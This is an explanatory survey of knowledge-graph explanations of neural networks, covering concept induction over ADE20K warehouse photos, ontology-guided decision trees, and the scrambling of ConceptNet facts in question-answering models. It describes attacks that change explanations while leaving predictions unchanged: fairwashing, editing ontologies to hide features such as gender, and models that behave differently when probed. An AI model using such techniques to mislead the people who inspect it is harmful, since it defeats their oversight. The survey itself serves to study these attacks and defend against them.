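# Adversarial attacks on knowledge-graph explanations, and the limits of explanations that ignore a model's internals

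## What knowledge-graph explanations are and what it means to attack one

A knowledge-graph explanation describes a neural network's behaviour using words and facts from a knowledge graph, a store of statements about the world that both people and programs can read. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "forest", by passing numbers through layers of simple units. An automatic training procedure sets the strengths of the connections between these units, called weights, so nobody writes down the steps the network follows. A person can learn almost nothing from reading the weights about why the network labelled one photograph "forest" and another "street". A knowledge graph already contains "tree" and "road", along with facts about how such things relate, so researchers have tried to use its vocabulary to explain what networks do.

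The words an explanation borrows from a knowledge graph may have little to do with what happens in the network, even when they sound sensible. An attacker can also tamper with what the explanation depends on to make it misleading.

### Knowledge graphs and ontologies

A knowledge graph represents facts as triples of the form (entity, relation, entity), such as (oak, is a kind of, tree) and (maple, is a kind of, tree). In a drawing of the graph, entities are points and relations are arrows between them. Formally, a knowledge graph consists of a set of entities, a set of relations and a set of statements (*Knowledge Graphs Meet Multi-Modal Learning*, 2024), so the two triples above form a graph with three entities, one relation and two statements. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase back to at least 1972 and its current use to Google's announcement of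 its Knowledge Graph in 2012, and notes that people still disagree about the definition. Volunteers build some of the large public graphs, including Wikidata, and many companies keep private ones for search and recommendation.

Some knowledge does not fit in a single triple about particular things. "Santiago is the capital of Chile" does, but "all capitals are cities" (both examples come from Hogan and colleagues) concerns every capital there is, and recording it takes an ontology or a set of rules. An ontology consists of the categories and logical rules that organise a knowledge graph. Given both statements, a program can deduce that Santiago is a city, although nobody entered that fact. The oak triple sits on the border, since it amounts to the rule "every oak is a tree", and ladders of such categories make up a large part of most ontologies. (Usage varies. Some authors reserve "ontology"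 for the general rules, and others include the facts about individual things.)

Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, use the same trees to show why an ontology might help to explain a network. Suppose that someone has extracted two rules from a network that labels photographs, here with a bench and a park filling in for the letters of the original:

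$$\text{oak} \wedge \text{bench} \to \text{park}, \qquad \text{maple} \wedge \text{bench} \to \text{park}.$$

Since oaks and maples are trees, the ontology suggests a single shorter rule:

$$\text{tree} \wedge \text{bench} \to \text{park}.$$

The short rule saves space, which would matter a good deal with hundreds of rules, but it does not follow from the two longer ones. A pine is also a tree, and neither of the original rules covers pines. The short rule may therefore misdescribe the network even if the ontology is right about trees. Unless oaks and maples are the only trees the network will ever receive as input, someone has to check what it does with a pine and a bench.

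### Three roles for the graph

In the example above, the graph supplies a vocabulary for describing the network's behaviour from outside, and the network itself never uses the graph. A researcher takes inputs that the network put in one class and inputs that it put elsewhere, links both groups to an ontology, and looks for a description that fits the first group and excludes the second. This search is called concept induction.

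Dragoni and Donadello propose a more elaborate version, the "explanation graph", in *A Knowledge-based Strategy For XAI*. In their running example, a classifier recognises a dish in a patient's photograph, and a separate explainer scores its ingredients. Relationships defined by an expert connect this output to the ontology concept "cold cuts". Other sources provide the facts that cold cuts contain animal fats and salt and that eating too much of them may lead to cardiovascular disease, and the patient's health record adds that the patient has hypertension. The patient may well find the resulting message useful, but only its starting point comes from the classifier. The facts about salt would be the same whatever feature of the photograph had led the classifier to cold cuts.

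A graph can also be part of the model's own input. A recommendation system may read triples that connect films to directors, and a question-answering system may look up facts before it answers. An explanation in this setting usually picks out the triples on which the output supposedly rested. Graph completion, the prediction of facts that are missing from a graph, offers a clear case. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) describes a method called Data Poisoning, which works on a model that represents each entity as a list of numbers:

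1. It calculates which small shift in the numbers for the prediction's subject would lower the prediction's score fastest.
2. It applies that shift and recalculates the scores of the known triples that have the same subject.
3. It returns the triples with the largest weighted drop in score as the explanation.

The method's inventors aptly call these triples "direct attacks", since under this approach the facts that best explain a prediction are the ones to remove to spoil it.

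The remaining role is to label hidden units, which lie between a network's input and output. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) collect the images that activate a given unit and search a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for a description of them. They distinguish this from earlier uses of concept induction, which dealt only with a system's inputs and outputs.

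Nobody seems to have counted how often each role occurs. The closest available count is in a review by Rajabi and Etminani (2022), *Knowledge-graph-based explainable AI*, which groups 40 articles from 2018 to 2021 by the stage at which they used a graph: 24 before modelling, nine within the model and eight after training, with one article in two groups. These stages do not correspond exactly to the roles, because a graph used after training might describe the model from outside or label its units. The review also left out recommendation and graph completion, two areas in which models use graphs directly.

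### Input-output explanations and internal activity

An input-output explanation uses only a model's inputs and outputs. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods of this kind, vary the input and measure how the output changes to estimate how much each input feature contributed. An explanation that labels hidden units has to read the model's internal activity, meaning the values those units take while the model processes an input.

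*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) divides explanations differently. It separates "feature-level" interpretation, which concerns the relation between input and output, from "model-level" interpretation, which concerns the model's components and their internal states, and it puts gradient methods in the feature-level group. A gradient does describe the relation between input and output, because it measures how quickly the output changes as each number in the input changes. But these methods calculate it from the weights, so under the narrower definition above, a gradient method is not an input-output explanation.

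Both kinds of explanation depend on a probe set, the collection of inputs used to observe the model. For example, Dalal and colleagues feed their network 1,370 photographs and record how its units respond.

A concept activation vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that separates examples of a concept from other examples, so only methods that read that activity can use one. To find the vector for stripes, a researcher records the activity for striped and unstriped images, trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets of recordings apart, and uses the classifier's weights as the direction.

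### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it sensible. It is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on, or how the model computes that output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse these properties and that doing so is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the program reached it.

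*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still not faithful, if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way. For example, a network that labels photographs "forest" or "not forest" might learn to respond only to green if the forest photographs in its training data were mostly green. A researcher might then run it on a probe set of fifty photographs and find that "contains a tree" fits every one that the network labelled "forest" and none of the others. That explanation is plausible and true of the photographs, but it is not faithful, because the network is responding to green. It would also label a mostly green picture of a billiard table "forest", even with no tree in it.

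Reading the explanation more carefully would not have revealed the error. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can judge only how plausible an explanation is, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether the explanation is faithful would not need it. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree and assessed for particular models and inputs, because every explanation simplifies and so will be wrong for some input.

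An explanation that ignores a network's internal activity can, at least in principle, be faithful about what the output depends on. A researcher who replaces trees with green walls and checks whether the label changes is gathering good evidence without opening the network. But two networks that give the same output on every possible input must receive the same input-output explanation, even if they compute that output differently. This would do no harm if two models made the same predictions if and only if they reasoned in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind many existing tests. If that assumption is false, input-output explanations miss part of what they might be expected to explain. In practice, a method that uses only a probe set must give the same explanation for any two networks that agree on that set, even if they differ on other inputs.

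### Two senses of "non-sensical"

Someone who calls an explanation nonsensical may mean that people cannot make sense of it. The software that Sarker and colleagues used described one group of photographs as containing a "SelfConnectedObject", which the ontology defines as any object that is not made up of disconnected parts. The photographs showed roads, which fit that definition. The description was therefore correct by the ontology's definition but almost useless to an ordinary reader.

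The word can also mean that an explanation reads well but is not about the model. Clearer wording fixes the first fault but not this one. A simple check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers, which destroys whatever it had learned, and produce the explanation again. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues for the principle that a method whose output stays the same after this change explains nothing about the model. The paper also sets out the broader requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation. Asking a panel of readers to judge "contains a tree" does not meet this requirement, because they would approve of it whether the network responded to trees or to green.

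### What an attacker can change

Write $f(x)$ for a model's output on an input $x$, and $g(f,x)$ for the explanation of that output. An ordinary adversarial example is a slightly altered input $x'$ that changes the prediction:

$$f(x') \neq f(x).$$

An attack on an explanation usually has the opposite requirement. In the notation of Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, the attacker wants

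$$g(f,x') \neq g(f,x) \quad \text{while} \quad f(x') \approx f(x).$$

The prediction stays the same, so anyone who monitors only the model's accuracy sees nothing wrong. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) separates attacks that force a particular explanation from attacks that only push the explanation as far as possible from the original. It also mentions a reversed attack, which changes the prediction but keeps the old explanation to make an ordinary adversarial example harder to spot. For explanations that list concepts, *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts attacks by whether they erase a relevant concept ("tree"), introduce an irrelevant one ("lake"), or do both.

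To attack an explanation through the input, an attacker must be able to alter what the model receives. Finding an alteration that changes the explanation but not the prediction is harder, and early methods needed the network's architecture and weights to do it, as *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) points out. Baniecki and Biecek report later methods that don't need access to the model. An attacker can also leave every input intact and choose which ones go into the probe set, since a biased sample can yield a different explanation of an unchanged model. Methods that use concept activation vectors also take examples of the concept as input, and *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) identifies subtle changes to these examples as a way to alter the interpretation.

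An attacker can change **the model** instead of the inputs, replacing its weights so that the new model $f'$ gives nearly the same outputs as $f$ but receives different explanations. The attacker must be able to retrain or edit the model, which normally only its owner can do. The owner may have a motive if a regulator is going to inspect the explanations. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) claims that a manipulated model can reproduce arbitrary target explanations while its class probabilities stay the same for all data points. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) discusses an easier option for a party that only supplies the explanations, which is to leave the data and the model alone and switch to an explanation algorithm that gives a more convenient answer.

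The effect of editing the graph depends on the graph's role. If the graph only supplies terms for describing the model's behaviour or hidden units, the model never reads it. An attacker who moves "oak" from under "tree" to under "furniture" can then change the explanation but not the model's predictions, so the condition $f(x') \approx f(x)$ holds automatically. The attacker needs only write access to the graph, not access to the model, and write access may not be hard to get if volunteers maintain the graph.

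If the model reads the graph, editing the graph changes the model's input and may well change the prediction. Some attacks aim to do this. In *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt suppress or modify facts in the training graph to make a model's predictions fail. An attack on the explanation has to find edits that change the explanation but leave the prediction unchanged. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, study this problem for networks that take graphs as input, with an attacker who knows little about the explanation method and can make only a limited number of edits. Their study covers these networks in general, and knowledge graphs have had less attention as targets in their own right. For example, Baniecki and Biecek's list of the ten most common attacks on explanations includes changes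 to data, models and the explanation method, but has no separate entry for the graph.

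## An image classifier explained from its labels and an ontology

Sarker and colleagues tried out concept induction on photographs of warehouses. Their experiment is small enough to check by hand, yet it has most of the problems that an input-output explanation can have.

### Six photographs and ten descriptions

The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection of about 20,000 pictures of scenes, each with a scene label and a list of the objects in view. The researchers picked three pictures with the label "outdoor warehouse" as positive examples and three with the label "indoor warehouse" as negative examples. They ignored everything in the lists except whether an object was present, and they kept only objects that they could easily match to their ontology. That left twenty different words:

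| Photograph | Scene label | Recorded objects |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | outdoor warehouse | road, window, door, wheel, sidewalk, truck, box, building |
| p2 | outdoor warehouse | tree, road, window, timber, building, lumber |
| p3 | outdoor warehouse | hand, sidewalk, clock, steps, door, face, building, window, road |
| n1 | indoor warehouse | shelf, ceiling, floor |
| n2 | indoor warehouse | box, floor, wall, ceiling, product |
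| n3 | indoor warehouse | ceiling, wall, shelf, floor, product |

The ontology was SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, a hierarchy of about 25,000 common terms. To connect the pictures to it, the researchers took these steps:

1. They entered each photograph as an entity.
2. They entered each recorded object as an entity too, with its category. The road in p1 became "road1", along with the statement that road1 is a Road. Where SUMO had no matching category, they created one and inserted it at what they considered an appropriate place in the hierarchy.
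3. They linked each photograph to its objects with a single relation, as in (p1, contains, road1).

They then ran DL-Learner, a program that searches for logical descriptions. It looks for descriptions that are true of every positive example and of no negative one. It prefers short descriptions, and in its standard setting it falls back on approximate ones if nothing fits perfectly. For the six warehouses it returned ten:

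- contains a window, contains a building, or contains a road (three descriptions);
- contains a Roadway, a Transitway, a LandTransitway, a LandArea or a SelfConnectedObject (five descriptions);
- contains no floor, or contains no ceiling (two descriptions).

In the program's notation, "contains a window" is $\exists \text{contains}.\text{Window}$ and "contains no floor" is $\forall \text{contains}.\neg\text{Floor}$, which literally means "everything it contains is something other than a floor".

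Readers can confirm five of the ten descriptions from the table. Only road, window and building occur in all three outdoor lists and no indoor list, and only floor and ceiling occur in every indoor list and no outdoor list. The other five descriptions, which have capitalised names, appear to be road again under broader headings, so the ten descriptions rest on five facts about the lists.

The researchers did not run a network. They took the scene labels that came with ADE20K and assumed that a trained network had produced them. A footnote concedes that this is not strictly true of the dataset's training portion, and adds that it doesn't matter for the demonstration. It doesn't, if the aim is to show that the software works. But no network's internal activity could have influenced the ten descriptions. They would be the same for every network that labels these six pictures correctly, and the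 same if nobody had ever built such a network. The paper presents its approach as a way to explain a network's activity "rather than the qualities of the input", yet qualities of the input are all that this experiment could find. (The researchers call their results very preliminary and say that they intend to apply the method to hidden units, so it would be unfair to read the ten descriptions as a claim about a real classifier.)

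### A formal definition of concept induction

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, give a compact definition. Concept induction starts with two groups of examples, the positive ones in $P$ and the negative ones in $N$. It also needs a knowledge base, $K$, which here means the ontology together with the facts about the pictures. It returns a description $E$ such that

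$$K \models E(p) \ \text{ for all } p \in P, \qquad K \not\models E(q) \ \text{ for all } q \in N.$$

The symbol $\models$ means "logically implies". The network does not appear in the definition. It matters only because somebody uses its outputs to sort the examples into $P$ and $N$. (Dalal and colleagues sort them by the activity of a hidden unit instead.)

If no description meets both conditions, the program returns approximations and scores them, for instance by coverage:

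$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : K \models E(p)\}| + |\{n \in N : K \not\models E(n)\}|}{|P \cup N|}.$$

"Contains a door" has a coverage of $(2+3)/6$, or about 0.83, because it is true of p1 and p3 but not of p2, and none of the indoor pictures has a door in its list. "Contains a window" scores a perfect 1. The formula counts only pictures in $P$ and $N$, so a perfect score does not guarantee that the explanation will hold for a seventh picture.

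The condition on the negative examples is also weaker than it looks. It requires only that $E(q)$ not follow from $K$, and a statement can be true without following from $K$. For example, "SelfConnectedObject" covers roads because a road is all in one piece. A shelf presumably is too, and two of the indoor pictures have shelves, so the description separates the two groups only because the program could not derive that a shelf is in one piece. "Contains no floor" also relies on missing information. A list that leaves out floors does not logically imply that the picture has none, so the program must have treated the lists as complete to return this description.

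### How many rules fit the same pictures

"Contains a window", "contains a road" and "contains a building" fit the six warehouses equally well, and so does "contains no floor". As predictions of what a network will do next, they are quite different. Here is how each would label three further pictures:

| New picture | "window" | "road" | "building" | "no floor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse interior with a window | outdoor | indoor | indoor | indoor |
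| Road across open fields | indoor | outdoor | indoor | outdoor |
| Windowless factory across a lawn | indoor | indoor | outdoor | outdoor |

It is easy to count how many rules survive in general. With $k$ yes-or-no concepts, a picture can show any of $2^k$ patterns of presence and absence. A rule assigns one of two labels to each pattern, so there are $2^{2^k}$ possible rules. Each distinct pattern that appears in the probe set settles one of those labels. If $n$ distinct patterns appear, the number of rules that fit all of them is

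$$2^{\,2^k - n}.$$

Suppose the only concepts are road, box, wall and door. The six warehouses then show six different patterns: p1 has a road, a box and a door, p2 only a road, p3 a road and a door, n1 none of the four, n2 a box and a wall, and n3 only a wall. Ten of the sixteen possible patterns never appear, so $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ rules fit perfectly, including "contains a road".

More photographs help only if they show new patterns of concepts. With window, road, building and floor as the four concepts, the three outdoor photographs share one pattern and the three indoor ones share another, so $n = 2$ and 16,384 rules fit. With all twenty recorded words, the number of rules that fit has more than 315,000 digits.

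DL-Learner prefers short descriptions, so it would never return most of these rules, which are extremely complicated. But several short rules also fit. Twenty words, each either present or absent, give forty one-word rules, and five of them still fit. The network also may not have learned a rule that is short in SUMO's vocabulary. It may respond to something the lists have no word for, such as daylight, so the count above is too low if anything.

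*A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (2022) formalizes this situation. It treats a black box as an observer's uncertainty over a set of transparent classifiers, all compatible with what the observer has learned from querying some of the inputs. On that view, someone who presents one of these classifiers as the explanation is claiming to know more than the queries revealed.

### Where the misleading concepts came from

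Sarker and colleagues ran four more tests with pictures of workrooms, markets and mountains. They report several odd results, which have different causes.

The main problem with "SelfConnectedObject" is that it is too abstract. SUMO includes philosophical categories that people wouldn't use to describe a warehouse. A filter for very general terms would have removed it, but "contains a road" would have remained and served the same purpose.

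In a test with eight warehouse pictures as positive examples and four workroom pictures as negative ones, DL-Learner described the warehouses as containing neither furniture nor industrial supply. Warehouses tend to be full of shelves, which many people would call furniture, but SUMO does not class a shelf as furniture. A reader who doesn't know this will misread the description. Sarker and colleagues add that, because of this classification, "no furniture" alone was not enough to tell the two groups apart, and they rightly conclude that the explanations depend on how the ontology classifies things.

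In another test, the positive examples were eight market pictures and the negative examples were the same twelve pictures of warehouses and workrooms. One description was "contains a SentientAgent", meaning a person or something like one. Every market picture showed people, but so did one warehouse picture, in which a man was driving a forklift. He was missing from that picture's annotation. Had he been included, the description's coverage would have dropped from perfect to 19 out of 20. Sarker and colleagues suggest that a human monitor could notice the missing man and correct the decision. But a network classifying the picture would receive its pixels, not its annotation, and might have responded to him.

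The probe set can also mislead. For four mountain pictures, compared with the same twelve warehouses and workrooms, DL-Learner returned "contains a BodyOfWater" because all four showed a river or a lake. The vocabulary is ordinary and the annotations may well be complete, but the sample has no mountain without water. A single picture can skew a description too. When workrooms were the positive examples, one description was "contains a durable good that is not a forest product". The exclusion of forest products seems to come from one outdoor warehouse picture that showed timber.

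Each cause has its own remedy: a plainer vocabulary, a different ontology, better annotation or more varied pictures. Better annotation may be the hardest to get outside datasets like ADE20K, where people have already labelled the objects. Sarker and colleagues propose using object-recognition software. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) considers the same idea and raises the objection that it explains one black box through others, but answers that the annotating software can be simpler and already trusted. That seems fair for common objects in clear view, but if the software misses men on forklifts, the explanation will omit them too.

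### The argument, premise by premise

The case against explanations that ignore a network's internals goes like this:

1. The explanation depends only on the probe inputs, the network's outputs for them, the annotations and the ontology.
2. Two networks that give the same outputs on the probe set therefore receive the same explanation.
3. Some networks agree on the probe set even though their outputs depend on different things, such as roads in one case and windows in the other.
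4. An explanation that names roads is not faithful to a network that responds to windows.
5. So the explanation is unfaithful to at least one of these networks, and nothing available to the method indicates which.

The explanation will probably still seem plausible, even if it is nonsensical. The argument proves only that this can happen. A particular explanation may still be right, since a network may have learned to respond to roads.

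Premise 1 is true by construction, and premise 2 follows from it. One could dispute premise 4 by reading "contains a road" as a summary of the probe set. That reading protects the explanation from the argument, but the explanation then describes only the photographs in that set, not what the network responds to.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The count of 1,024 rules shows that such networks are possible, but not that training produces them. An experiment by a group at the National Technical University of Athens suggests that trained networks can do well on realistic pictures while depending on different things.

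### Choosing pictures that separate the rules

The Athens group also works from inputs and outputs. Dervakos, Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs*, use the graph to provide the terminology for their explanations, which is the role SUMO played for the warehouses. In an earlier paper from the group, Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues, in *Semantic Queries Explaining Opaque Machine Learning Classifiers*, express an explanation as a query to a knowledge base, such as "find every picture that contains a large cube and a large cylinder". They compare the set of pictures that the query returns with the set that the network put in the class:

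- The explanation is exact if the two sets are identical.
- It is an under-explanation if every picture returned is in the class, so that the query works as a sufficient condition on this dataset.
- It is an over-explanation if the query returns every picture in the class, perhaps along with others, so that it works as a necessary condition.

Liartis and colleagues' algorithm finds candidate explanations by starting with the most detailed query for each picture in the class. It then repeatedly takes the two queries that differ least, replaces them with the most specific query that covers both, and removes redundant parts. An exact explanation does not always exist. Looser explanations usually do, but the researchers remark that most of these are not very helpful.

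They tested the method on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of artificial pictures of simple shapes with a misleading pattern deliberately included. Pictures in class 1 contain a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training and validation pictures of that class, the large cube is always grey, but in the test pictures it can have other colours. The network scored 99.4% on the validation pictures, but it put only 118 of the 750 class 1 test pictures in class 1.

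This is an example of premise 3 in a trained network. On the validation pictures, the network behaved almost exactly like an ideal network that had learned "large cube and large cylinder". Its behaviour on the test pictures showed that colour also mattered.

The best under-explanation for class 1 was "a large gray cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object", which returned 83 pictures, all of which the network had put in the class. To find out which parts mattered, Liartis and colleagues dropped one condition at a time:

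| Query | Returned pictures in class 1 | Returned pictures in other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Large gray cube, large cylinder, large metal object | 83 | 0 |
| Without the metal object | 93 | 0 |
| Without "gray" | 108 | 547 |

So the search had included the metal object by chance, but "gray" mattered to the classification. Two pictures from class 3 support this conclusion, since the network mistook both for class 1 and both contained a large gray cube. Liartis and colleagues say that the query without the metal object returned almost the entire class, which is an overstatement given that the network put 125 pictures in class 1.

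Liartis and colleagues discovered this without examining the network's internals, which is a point in favour of input-output methods. They edited the query and looked again at existing predictions, without altering any pictures. But this worked because the test pictures varied the cube's colour independently of its shape. On the validation pictures, where every large cube in class 1 was gray, dropping "gray" would have made little or no difference, and the shorter query would have looked like the better explanation.

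The first objection to the argument has merit, because somebody who can choose or alter the inputs can narrow down the 1,024 rules. Each picture with a new pattern halves the number that remain. The three imagined pictures above would decide between "window", "road", "building" and "no floor", and a fourth, of a room with its ceiling out of frame, would separate "no floor" from "no ceiling".

So few tests are enough only if one of those five rules is correct. Without this assumption, it takes ten more pictures to settle the rule for four concepts, and more than a million for twenty. Some of those pictures would be hard to find or to fake convincingly. No set of pictures can distinguish networks that give the same output for every input. The premises therefore still hold, but a well-chosen probe set makes the failure they describe much less likely.

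### Decision trees that follow an ontology

Some methods create new inputs automatically. Trepan, an algorithm from the 1990s, imitates a network with a decision tree, a flow chart of questions that ends in a label. Other tree-building algorithms run short of data as the tree gets deeper, because fewer examples reach each branch. Trepan avoids this by generating new examples that satisfy a branch's conditions and using the network to label them.

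Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, present a version called Trepan Reloaded, which uses an ontology to decide what to ask. Standard Trepan chooses questions largely by information gain, $IG$, a measure of how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the label. Trepan Reloaded reduces the gain for features that correspond to very specific concepts, on the theory that people understand general ones more easily. If $s(X)$ is the number of concepts that fall under feature $X$ in the ontology, counting $X$ itself, and $s(T)$ is the number in the whole ontology, then

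$$IC(X) = 1 - \frac{\log s(X)}{\log s(T)}, \qquad IG'(X) = \bigl(1 - IC(X)\bigr)\, IG(X).$$

In a small example ontology for loans, "LoanApplicant" covers 2 of 13 concepts. Its $IC$ is 0.73, so it keeps 27% of its information gain. A feature missing from the ontology has its gain set to zero, so the tree never splits on it.

This method has advantages over the warehouse experiment. Confalonieri and colleagues trained real networks, one on loan decisions and one on heart disease, and the questions in the trees are about features that the networks take as input, so they don't depend on an annotator. But the ontology now affects which features the explanation mentions as well as what it calls them. One of the loan trees splits on gender first, because the ontology ranks gender as more abstract than being married or self-employed. It leaves out credit history and education, because the ontology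 has no concepts for them. An applicant who read this tree might well conclude that the network relies on gender and not on credit history, but both impressions could come from the ontology.

It would also be easy to abuse. A lender that removed "gender" from the ontology would get a tree without gender in it, even if the network used gender. The only sign might be a drop in fidelity, which Confalonieri and colleagues define as the share of cases in which the tree and the network agree. Fidelity is narrower than faithfulness, because a tree can agree with a network for the wrong reasons. Their results suggest that the drop could be hard to spot. On average, the loan trees agreed with the network in about 92.7% of cases without the ontology and 92.6% with it. For heart disease, the figures were about 89% and 88%. In the loan example, trees that use different features match the network about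 equally often, much as "window" and "road" both fit the warehouses.

The ontology did make the trees easier to use. Confalonieri and colleagues recruited 63 volunteers, mostly students, friends and acquaintances, and gave them trees of both kinds without telling them which was which:

| Task | Correct, standard Trepan | Correct, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tree to classify a case | 87% | 94% |
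| Judge whether a statement about the tree's decisions is true | 78% | 90% |
| Say what a person could do to change the outcome | 49% | 67% |

The volunteers were also faster with the trees built using the ontology, taking 24 seconds on average to classify a case, compared with 43 seconds with standard Trepan's trees. The sample was small and hardly random, but the improvement appeared in every task, and Confalonieri and colleagues accounted for tree size when analysing the first two.

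The study, however, counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree. One question asked whether a person's level of education could affect a loan decision. If the tree left education out, a volunteer who answered no would score a point even if education mattered a great deal to the network. The study is good evidence that people can read these trees, but it did not test whether they came away with true beliefs about the network. The fidelity figures are the only evidence on that question.

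### When a good prediction is enough

The remaining objection is that many people don't need to know how a network works. Someone who wants to know which pictures the network will label "outdoor warehouse" can use "contains a road" if it gives the right answer, regardless of whether the network responds to roads or to windows. For this user, a tree that agrees with the network 92% of the time is useful, and an ontology that makes the tree quicker to read is an improvement.

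It depends on future inputs resembling the probe set, though. The rule "a large cube and a large cylinder means class 1" would have predicted the CLEVR-Hans3 network's outputs almost perfectly on the validation pictures. On the test pictures of class 1, which all fit that description, the rule would have been right 118 times out of 750.

It also depends on what the user does with the prediction. The volunteers who had to say how a person could get a different outcome needed to know what the output depends on, because changing a feature that is only correlated with the real cause will not change the decision. A rejected applicant needs to know the same thing, as does a regulator who asks whether gender plays a part. Input-output methods can help these people if someone varies the right features and reports the results honestly. But the network's owner may have a stake in the answer, and can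 build a model that behaves differently when it is being probed.

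## Question-answering and recommendation models that keep working when their knowledge graph is scrambled

Some question-answering and recommendation models use a knowledge graph to produce their output. Their designers offer the facts with the highest attention weights as an explanation of that output. Researchers can test these models more directly than the warehouse experiment allowed, where no network used the ontology, by changing the facts and checking whether the model performs worse. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, scrambled every fact in the graphs that four such models used, and the models often did about as well as before.

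### How the models combine text with a graph

The question-answering models choose between several possible answers to questions that take common sense. One question concerns James, who decides not to print his cards because he wants to be more personal, and asks what type of cards he chose instead. For a question $x$ and a possible answer $y$, a model takes these steps:

1. A text encoder, here the language model BERT-Base, turns the question and the answer into a list of numbers, $h_{\text{text}}$.
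2. The system looks up the concepts that they mention in ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday facts, and takes the edges (that is, the triples) that go with them.
3. A graph encoder turns this small graph into a second list of numbers, $h_{\text{graph}}$, called the graph embedding.
4. A classifier reads both lists, joined end to end, and scores the pair:

$$S(x,y) = F_{\text{cls}}\bigl(h_{\text{text}} \oplus h_{\text{graph}}\bigr).$$

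The answer with the highest score wins.

In the models that Raman and colleagues tested, the graph encoder looks at paths, which are chains of one or more edges between concepts. It gives each path $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$, called attention, and mixes the paths in those proportions. In outline,

$$h_{\text{graph}} = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

The path with the largest weight then serves as the explanation. For the question about James and the answer "handwritten", that path was (print, is an antonym of, handwritten), which most people would accept as a reason.

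An explanation based on attention weights draws on the model's internal activity, not just its inputs and outputs. But the weights describe only how the graph encoder mixes the paths, not how the classifier uses the mixture, if it uses it at all. Because the weights add up to 1, some path ranks first even when the graph has no effect on the answer. A large weight also doesn't show that the model interprets "antonym" as a person would.

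The recommendation models represent each user and item as a list of numbers, and score a pair by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The graph, which links items such as films to related things, helps determine these lists. These models also use attention to select which neighbouring items or relations to draw on, and the attention weights supposedly explain why a model recommended a film.

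### Five ways to scramble a graph

Raman and colleagues trained each model on the original graph and measured its performance on test data. Without retraining the model, they then altered every edge in the graph and measured its performance again. They argued that if a model used the graph as people do, it should do worse once the graph no longer made sense.

Four of their methods follow simple rules:

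- **Relation swapping** picks two edges at random and exchanges their relations.
- **Relation replacement** picks an edge and gives it the least plausible relation available for its two entities.
- **Edge rewiring** picks an edge and moves one end to an entity that was not a neighbour of the other end.
- **Edge deletion** removes edges until only ten are left in the whole graph.

The fifth method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called a policy improves by trial and error according to a reward. The policy is meant to make the graph as implausible as possible while keeping the model's performance as high as possible. At each step it draws an entity at random, selects one of its edges and replaces the relation, choosing only from the replacements that would make the graph least plausible. The reward is based on the model's performance, and for the question-answering models it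 rises as the model's predictions get closer to the true answers.

To measure plausibility, Raman and colleagues used a separate program $s_G$, trained on the original graph $G$, that estimates how likely a triple is to belong there. The aggregated triple score of an altered graph $G'$ with the set of triples $T'$ is the average over those triples:

$$\text{ATS}(G,G') = \frac{1}{|T'|}\sum_{(e_1,\,r,\,e_2)\in T'} s_G(e_1,r,e_2).$$

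The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the facts in a graph are believable, without accounting for missing facts. The original ConceptNet scores about 0.94 against itself because $s_G$ is not perfect. Relation replacement and the policy each lower the score to about 0.3. Edge deletion leaves it at about 0.93 because the ten remaining edges are as true as before.

Two other measures compare the graphs' structure. The first compares how closely each entity's neighbours connect with one another, and the second compares how many edges each entity has. The second is hard to interpret because, by its definition, it should hardly change when edges only swap relations, yet for ConceptNet it falls from 1 to below 0.01.

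### Question answering on a scrambled graph

Raman and colleagues tested two question-answering models, RN and MHGRN, on two sets of multiple-choice questions, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs:

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
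| Original | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
| Relations swapped | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
| Relations replaced | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Edges rewired | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| Edges deleted | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Relations replaced by the policy | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |

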